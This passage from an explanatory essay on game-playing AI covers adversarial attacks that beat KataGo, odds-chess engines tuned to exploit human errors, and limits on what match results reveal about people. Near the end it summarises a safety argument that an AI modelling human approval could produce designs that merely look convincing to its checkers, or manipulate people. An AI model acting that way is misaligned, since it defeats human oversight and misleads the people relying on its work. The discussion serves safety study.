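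A match against professionals would probably not reveal this weakness. The adversary's way of playing loses to any competent person, so a professional has no reason to try it. Self-play can miss the weakness too, because a copy of KataGo that misjudges the ring as safe will not try to capture one. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same attack works on five other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. AlphaGo may also have had the weakness, and Master's 60 wins over professionals would not show whether it did.

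KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting some of the program's self-play games from positions like those in the attack. These games made up 0.08% of the total when the change began in December 2022, and later a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained program and two defences of their own. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's.

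Each repaired version of KataGo beat the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new ones:

| Defended program | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further attack positions in training | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
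| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |

The repairs made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. But KataGo still lost to new rings that differ from the old ones in ways that matter little to a person, who can learn a single defence against all of them. The program with the vision transformer also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may do little to make a program explore.

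More recent work has not changed this picture much. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the win rate of more than 97% as an example of such attacks defeating a leading program. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) proposes a form of self-play that seeks out positions the network misjudges, and suggests that it could make programs less prone to attack, but nobody has yet tested this by training a program this way and attacking it.

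KataGo's results also show that whether an agent counts as specialised can depend on which non-human opponents are chosen. KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. Judged by the adversary's results alone, it looks extremely specialised in human styles, although its developer did not select for wins against people. A fair comparison has to leave out opponents trained only to beat the agent being tested, because nearly any agent would look specialised against them.

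### Chess engines built to beat people

Developers have tuned some chess engines to beat people. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, has versions for odds chess, in which the engine starts without one or more of its pieces. An ordinary engine is badly suited to odds chess because it assumes that the opponent will reply well, and a position without a queen is lost against good replies. The moves that delay defeat longest against a perfect player are often quiet ones that give a person few chances to go wrong.

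A Go match in July 2026 may show the same problem. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after starting with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a person might need six stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months, but he won with ordinary Go. In the second game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he followed a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves without an error, then cut a large group in two and won the fight. He later said that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind. Three games are too few to establish the right handicap, and Shin was not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

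Leela's developers began with a setting called contempt, which adjusts the engine's play for a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that with ordinary networks, play got worse quickly as they removed more pieces. When a bishop was missing, the network seemed to play as if it were still there and neglected the resulting weak pawns.

The developers then trained networks for the task. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the training data as knight-odds games between the original engine with contempt and another engine that imitated strong human play. A specialised network played 18 games without a knight against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. It won 14, drew two and lost two, for a score of 83%. The best earlier result was 33%, by the engine Komodo Dragon over 21 games against grandmasters. The opponents were different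 and Lenderman's match was unofficial, so the gap is only a rough measure of the gain.

Joshi changed the search as well. To choose a move, Leela's standard search builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more and more of its visits on the replies that are best for the opponent. Search-contempt does this only until an opponent's position has received a set number of visits, N. After that, it freezes the distribution and samples the opponent's replies in those proportions:

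P(reply a) = (visits to a before the freeze) / N

Suppose Leela can set a trap that gives it an expected score of 0.10 if the opponent finds the right reply and 0.60 if not. A quiet move gives 0.15 whatever the opponent does. A standard search eventually puts almost all its visits on the right reply, so it values the trap at about 0.10 and plays the quiet move. Search-contempt freezes the distribution of visits and averages over the replies of a fallible opponent instead of assuming the worst case. If 40% of the visits had gone to the wrong reply when the distribution froze, it values the trap at 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.30 and sets it.

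Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With the standard search, the engine did worse when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800. The larger search improved its play against a perfect opponent, which made it worse at beating the imperfect one it faced. According to Joshi, search-contempt also added about 150 Elo points to the odds engines' ratings against people online. The method's drawback is that the weaker the engine assumes its opponent to be, the more it favours moves that may be objectively bad.

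Even a specialised engine depends on people making mistakes, and they make more of them when they are short of time. In March 2026, the developers offered $300 to the first titled player to score better than even over 30 games against a version of Leela that gives up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games in which most players had three minutes each and no extra time. The organisers then added one second per move, and Leela's performance rating fell by over a hundred points, although experience from the faster games may also have helped the players. After more than 400 games at the slower speed, Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize by scoring 20–14. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who ran the challenge, expects Leela's results to fall further with every added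 minute.

AlphaGo's search used part of this approach, since its policy network suggested the replies that a strong human would probably choose. But in the search formula that Silver and colleagues give, a move receives a bonus proportional to the probability the network assigns it, divided by one plus the number of times the search has already tried it. The more often the search tried a reply, the less its resemblance to human play mattered. Search-contempt instead keeps the expectation of human-like replies fixed.

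AlphaStar came closer to deliberate specialisation, because DeepMind used human replays to keep human strategies in its training games. But the league rewarded its main agents for beating other agents that were also improving, including exploiters trained to exploit their mistakes. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI described accepting a weaker move because a human would probably respond badly to it. The best-documented fix, OpenAI's addition of the early wand, made its bot harder for any opponent to exploit.

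### Rating one agent against people and programs

Nobody has published the experiment that would test the three systems for specialisation directly. A laboratory would freeze one checkpoint and rate it twice, once from games against people and once from games against programs of the same strength. The difference is

D = R(people) − R(programs)

A D clearly above zero would be a sign of specialisation.

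Both groups of opponents need ratings on a common scale, which requires people and programs to play each other in games without the agent. Otherwise a rating of 2,000 could represent different strengths for a person and a program. The programs should also come from several developers, and none should have learned from human games or trained against the agent. Programs that had learned from human games would play partly like people, so D could be close to zero even for a specialised agent.

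A positive D would not prove that match results had caused the specialisation. People get tired and nervous, and most have never played the agent before, so any program might do better against them. The laboratory would need a control, an agent trained in the same way except that nobody used results against people to change or select it.

Suppose all the opponents are rated 2,000. The agent wins 75% of its games against people and 60% against programs, which gives it ratings of about 2,191 and 2,070, and a difference, D, of about 120. The control wins 70% and 58%, so its D is about 91. Only about 29 of the agent's 120 points could then come from using human results.

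Measuring a small difference takes many games. When scores are near 50%, estimating a single D to within 100 points at 95% confidence takes about 93 games against each group. Comparing the agent with its control to the same precision takes about 185 games per group for each of them. Narrowing the margin on that comparison to the 29 points in the example would take about 2,200 games per group for each. AlphaStar Final played 90 games on the ladder, split between three agents.

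Lopsided games are even less informative. At a 99% win rate, like OpenAI Five's in the Arena, a game gives about one twenty-fifth as much information about the rating difference as a game between equals. A handicap would make the games closer but also change what the experiment measures, since ordinary engines play handicap games badly against people. An earlier, weaker checkpoint would avoid that problem, though the results might not apply to the final agent.

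There were also no suitable programs to play against when these systems had their matches. In the Go ratings that Silver and Hassabis published, Crazy Stone had about 1,900 points, over 1,000 fewer than even the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Vinyals and colleagues write that no earlier StarCraft agent had come close to the best players. OpenAI's hand-written Dota bot could not beat amateurs. Each laboratory would have had to train its own non-human opponents, and these might have shared the agent's habits.

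Leela's developers have done a small part of the experiment. When they gave the queen-odds engine a larger network, it gained about 50 Elo points in tests against other bots. The forum post *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that early results against people seemed to show a similar or larger gain. If the gain against people settles well above 50, the new network has become better at beating people in particular, but if it stays near 50, the engine may only have become better at playing without a queen. If the bots imitate people, as the opponent in Leela's earlier training did, equal gains could have either explanation.

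## How much human information match results can carry

Nobody directly measured whether the three systems were specialised in beating people, but a counting argument can set an upper limit on how much their developers could have learned about people from wins and losses. If each result is the answer to a yes-or-no question, the limit depends on the number of designs those answers could lead to.

### Counting the possible designs

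Suppose a team decides in advance to keep design A if its agent wins a game against a professional and to switch to design B if it loses. That game can lead to two designs. If the team bases another decision on a second game, there are four possible sequences of results. Each further game doubles that number, so k games can lead to at most 2^k different designs.

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 2^k equally likely designs takes k bits. If each game ends in a win or a loss, k games have 2^k possible results, and those results carry at most k bits about the people who played them.

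The limit still applies if the team changes the program after every game, because those changes add no histories. Luck in training doesn't raise it, since luck contains no information about people. Further self-play doesn't raise it either, because months of self-play may improve a program enormously but add no information about the professionals it played before. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a related measure of how much an analyst has learned from data, which likewise doesn't grow when the analyst processes the results further.

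### OpenAI Five's 24 games

Berner and colleagues list 24 games against high-skill players, of which OpenAI Five won 19 and lost five. Each win or loss carries at most one bit of information, so the results carry at most 24 bits, enough to pick one of about 16.8 million designs.

The results carry less than that because the program usually won, and an expected result is less informative than a surprising one. A result with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. At the program's overall win rate of 79%, a win carries 0.34 bits and a loss 2.26, so all 24 games carry about 18 bits, 11 of them from the five losses. This assumes the win rate is known beforehand. If it isn't, recording how many games the program lost and which ones takes about 20 bits.

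Some of the 24 results came too early or too late to matter much. Four games took place before the training run began, and the last two were the match against OG. But the list covers only major matches. Berner and colleagues write that the program also played many amateurs and professionals during training, and they thank five "benchmark players" and 18 playtesters. Each of those games could add at most one bit. Even the 7,257 results from the Arena, which closed a day before training ended, carry only about 370 bits, because the program won nearly every time.

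OpenAI Five's final network had 158.5 million parameters, more than six million for every bit in the 24 results. This suggests, but only weakly, that the program's skill came almost entirely from sources other than those results, because a parameter count is a poor measure of how much information a network contains. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that estimates based on parameter counts are too high to be useful for today's large models. Using a different measure, it finds that popular models have fairly short descriptions. A single bit can also determine which of two training methods is used, and the resulting networks may differ in every parameter.

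Used perfectly, 24 bits could make a large difference, because they could identify the best of 16.8 million possible designs. If the designs' strengths against people were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 Elo points, the best would on average be up to 5.8 standard deviations, or about 115 points, stronger than a typical one.

No team could learn nearly this much, because a single result mostly reflects luck. Suppose a program used to be equal to its opponent, and its team thinks a change is equally likely to have had no effect or to have made the program 50 Elo points stronger. The program's chance of winning is then either 50% or 57%, and one game provides only about 0.004 bits of information about which is true. All 24 games would provide less than a tenth of a bit.

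### What the developers saw besides the score

The limit of one bit per game applies only if the developers learn nothing except who won. In practice they watched the games and talked to the players.

A replay contains far more information than a result. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at each of roughly 20,000 steps in a game, or 320 million values. Most of them barely changed from one step to the next, and a developer watching the game would remember very little of them. But even the length of a game can be more informative than the result. The 24 games lasted between 15 and 52 minutes, a range of 38 whole-minute values, so a game's length can carry up to about five bits.

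A player's choice or comment can also carry more information than a match score. If a Dota player might buy any of 128 items early, naming one takes seven bits, while the results of Pajkatt's three games against the one-against-one bot carry at most three. From the score alone, OpenAI would have known that its bot could lose, but not that buying a magic wand had played a part.

Large collections of replays contain even more human information. By August 2017, OpenAI had downloaded 5.8 million expert-level games because it was considering imitation as a starting point for five-against-five play. It ultimately trained OpenAI Five without these replays. If OpenAI Five had learned from them, 24 match results would have been a negligible part of the information it got from humans.

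Bits also measure how many options a choice rules out, not how much the choice matters. In August 2018, after feedback from the Dota community, OpenAI replaced five couriers with one. Choosing between the two rules takes one bit, but the training run had produced about 136,000 more versions of OpenAI Five by early April 2019, all from games played under the new rule.

A result can also lead developers to use knowledge they already had. If a program loses to an early attack, its developers may remember how people usually defend against such attacks and write that into the reward function. The loss carries only one bit, and the rest of the human information comes from the developers. The counting argument limits the information that results can carry, but not the information that developers add in response.

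### Testing again and again on people

Overfitting to a reused test means making choices that raise the score on that test without improving performance elsewhere. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies how this happens in machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predicted labels for a set of examples, such as whether people would rate each photograph highly. The organiser keeps the correct labels secret and publishes each submission's score on a leaderboard, so participants can use the scores to decide what to try next.

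Blum and Hardt show that participants can climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the task:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%. On average, they match the secret labels slightly more often than chance.
3. For each example, submit the label that most of the remaining lists give.

With 400 random lists and 4,000 secret labels, the combined list would get about 57% right on the leaderboard but still only 50% on new examples.

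Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Their counting argument shows that this works because published scores can improve by the margin only a limited number of times, so few sequences of scores are possible. For 1,000 submissions and a margin of five percentage points, their formula gives at most about 360 bits. If the organiser instead published every score to the nearest five points, the participant could receive up to about 4,400 bits.

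They also tested the method on 1,785 submissions from a real competition run by Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests. There was little overfitting to correct. The leading submissions even did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the labels Kaggle had held back, though chance could explain the difference. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. AlphaGo Zero used a similar rule, requiring a new checkpoint to win more than 55% of its games.

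Having few bits doesn't by itself prevent overfitting. According to a standard result in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, if k bits can describe a model, its score on a test of N examples is very likely to be off by no more than a small constant times √(k/N). This bound is small when N is much larger than k. But if OpenAI had used its 24 games as a fixed test and drawn one bit from each, k and N would both be 24, and the bound would allow an error of about 60 percentage points in the win rate.

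Matches against professionals are only partly like a reused test set. A leaderboard scores every submission on the same labels, but a human opponent plays a new game each time and can try a different strategy. OpenAI Five also faced a different team in each major match after June 2018, so overfitting to any one team would have been hard.

The developers went back to some of the same players. MaNa played AlphaStar in December 2018 and again in January 2019, and later advised DeepMind. Blitz lost to OpenAI's one-against-one bot in 2017, and Berner and colleagues thank him for serving as a benchmark player and for his advice on Dota. If a team kept changing its bot until the bot beat one such player, the team might fix only the weaknesses this player happened to find.

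The last tests guarded against that, as Kaggle's held-back labels do. OG and the public teams in the Arena had not helped to develop OpenAI Five, and most of AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net had no part in its development. The programs still did well, so the developers probably had not overfitted to their earlier opponents. But a program that had adapted to habits most players share would also pass such tests.

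OpenAI used ratings from games against a pool of reference agents to help decide which changes to keep. That made the pool closer to a reused test than its matches against professionals were, although the team kept adding stronger agents as OpenAI Five surpassed the old ones. Any overfitting to the pool would have been to the habits of OpenAI's own agents, which would not have helped OpenAI Five against people.

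### The argument for avoiding models of humans

Some AI safety researchers think it can be safer to keep human information out of a system. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make this case in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a very wide range of tasks. Both were affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and Kumar also worked at DeepMind. They use "human models" to mean models that a system learns from what people say they want, what they approve of or how they behave.

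Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AGI that designs a city's transport network. Its developers first try it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks convincing. The people checking the design use the same human judgement the system has learned to satisfy, so their check is less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. A high score is then weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

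Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building a system that models humans. A faulty system that understands people could manipulate them more easily than one that doesn't. Detailed simulations of people might be able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models raise this risk only slightly.

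Kumar and Garrabrant do consider testing as a way for human information to enter a system. If people reject a flawed design and debug the system that produced it, the process as a whole can start to favour systems whose flaws people fail to notice, even if no single version contains a model of humans. They call this "outer-loop optimisation" and consider it less worrying than the optimisation inside training, which is stronger and happens more often.

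By early April 2019, OpenAI Five's learning algorithm had taken about seven million steps, while Berner and colleagues list only 25 changes that people made to the program or its game during the run. These counts do not settle whether the algorithm or the people had more influence, because a change to the game affects every learning step that follows.

The comparison with game agents is also limited because people can misjudge whether a transport network is good, whereas the rules decide who has won a game of Go. A program can't win by making a bad position look good to its developers. Human approval mattered more when OpenAI's team watched its bot before the match with Arteezy and judged its opening poor and the rest of its play superb.

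The exam comparison fits AlphaStar better, because it learned from replays of ladder games and its main test was on the ladder, somewhat like a student who had studied past papers. Its rank is still a fair measure of how well it did against ladder players, but it is weaker evidence of how it would do against opponents with other habits. OpenAI Five had seen almost no human games before it played people, so its matches were a more independent test.

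The main argument against keeping human information out is that it would also prevent people from supervising how a system reasons, and such supervision could make the system much safer. Feedback on reasoning passes on more about how people think than feedback on results, which can be fairly independent of who gives it.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties. A system that knows nothing about what people want is hard to put to good use, and imitating parts of human thinking may be the best way to do some tasks well. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them, and the same must be true of Dota 2, which people made for other people to play. Kumar and Garrabrant still expect an AI that learns in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video.

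### Influence and models of people

Results against people influence an agent's design if different play by those people would have changed the design. An agent has a model of people if part of it predicts what people do or think and the agent uses those predictions. Either can be true without the other.

The training of OpenAI's one-against-one bot after it lost to Pajkatt is a good test of this distinction. His early wand clearly influenced the bot, because OpenAI added his item build to the training list, but whatever the bot then learned about wands came from self-play. It could learn how much health a wand restores and when a fight against its owner is too risky without knowing what Pajkatt was thinking or how people differ from bots.

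If OpenAI had instead picked the same item build at random, the bot would have trained on the same list and learned the same things, apart from chance differences in training. So nothing in the bot could depend on the idea having come from a person.

A bot can also come to play like people without any influence from them. OpenAI reports that a semi-professional tester surprised Arteezy with a strategy learned from the bot. Arteezy said the strategy was uncommon, but that another player, Paparazi, had once used it against him. The bot probably found the strategy in self-play. If so, the bot and Paparazi used the same strategy only because it works in Dota.

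AlphaGo's policy network is a clearer case of a human model, because DeepMind trained it to predict strong players' moves and the search used those predictions. It fits the broad definition in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which includes imitations of human behaviour. But the model is narrow, since a network can predict a move without representing what the player wants or believes. AlphaStar's imitation network is similar, and neither network needed match results to learn from people.

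The distinction between training against copies and training against people becomes less clear when enough human influence enters the training games. One early wand is far too little to describe how people play. If OpenAI had copied thousands of choices from human opponents into the bot's training games, its copies would have begun to act more like people, and by learning to anticipate them, the bot would have learned to anticipate people too. OpenAI Five took only a small step in this direction by practising against copies that carried items people often buy.
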